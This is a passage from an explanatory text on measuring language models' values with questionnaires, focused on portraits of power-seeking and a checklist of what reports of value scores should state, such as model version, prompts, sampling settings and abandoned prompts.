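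A stable way of answering questionnaires is a real property of the model, and it could matter to someone who uses the model to simulate survey respondents. The results would support a claim such as "under the tested prompts, the default assistant consistently gave low ratings to portraits of people who want power", but not a prediction about how the assistant would use permissions it is given.

If different methods all point to a trait, researchers can say that this version of the model gives little weight to status and control for their own sake in the kinds of situation they tested. They don't need to know whether the model has experiences or wants anything in the human sense.

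Results will often be mixed. A model might pass every test except those run after emotional conversations, and researchers could then limit the claim of a stable trait to other uses. They might also reach different conclusions about dominance and wealth.

### What a report of value scores should state

Readers can judge a score only if they know how the researchers produced it. Combining Lin's checklist with the problems specific to value questionnaires, a report should state:

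- whether the claim concerns the weights, the default assistant, a product or a persona;
- the exact model version and the dates of testing;
- the full system prompt, or the fact that there was none, and any tools or memory;
- the version of the questionnaire, every wording and answer order, and whether the items shared a conversation;
- the temperature, other sampling settings, and whether the model reasoned before answering;
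- the number of runs, wordings and contexts, and how much the score varied across each;
- raw and centred scores, refusals, and separate results for dominance and resources;
- any evidence from outside the questionnaire, including tests that failed;
- every prompt that the researchers tried and dropped.

A product name doesn't identify the exact version tested, because companies update models without changing their names. Lin cites a study that found large differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on several tasks. People who test a model through its public website often can't find out the exact version, and should say so when that happens.

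Prompts that researchers try but leave out of their results matter because trying another one takes almost no effort. If a model has no unusual tendency and a researcher tries 20 independent prompts, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one gives a result significant at the 5 per cent level. Lin therefore recommends that researchers register the main comparison before collecting data and label everything else as exploratory.
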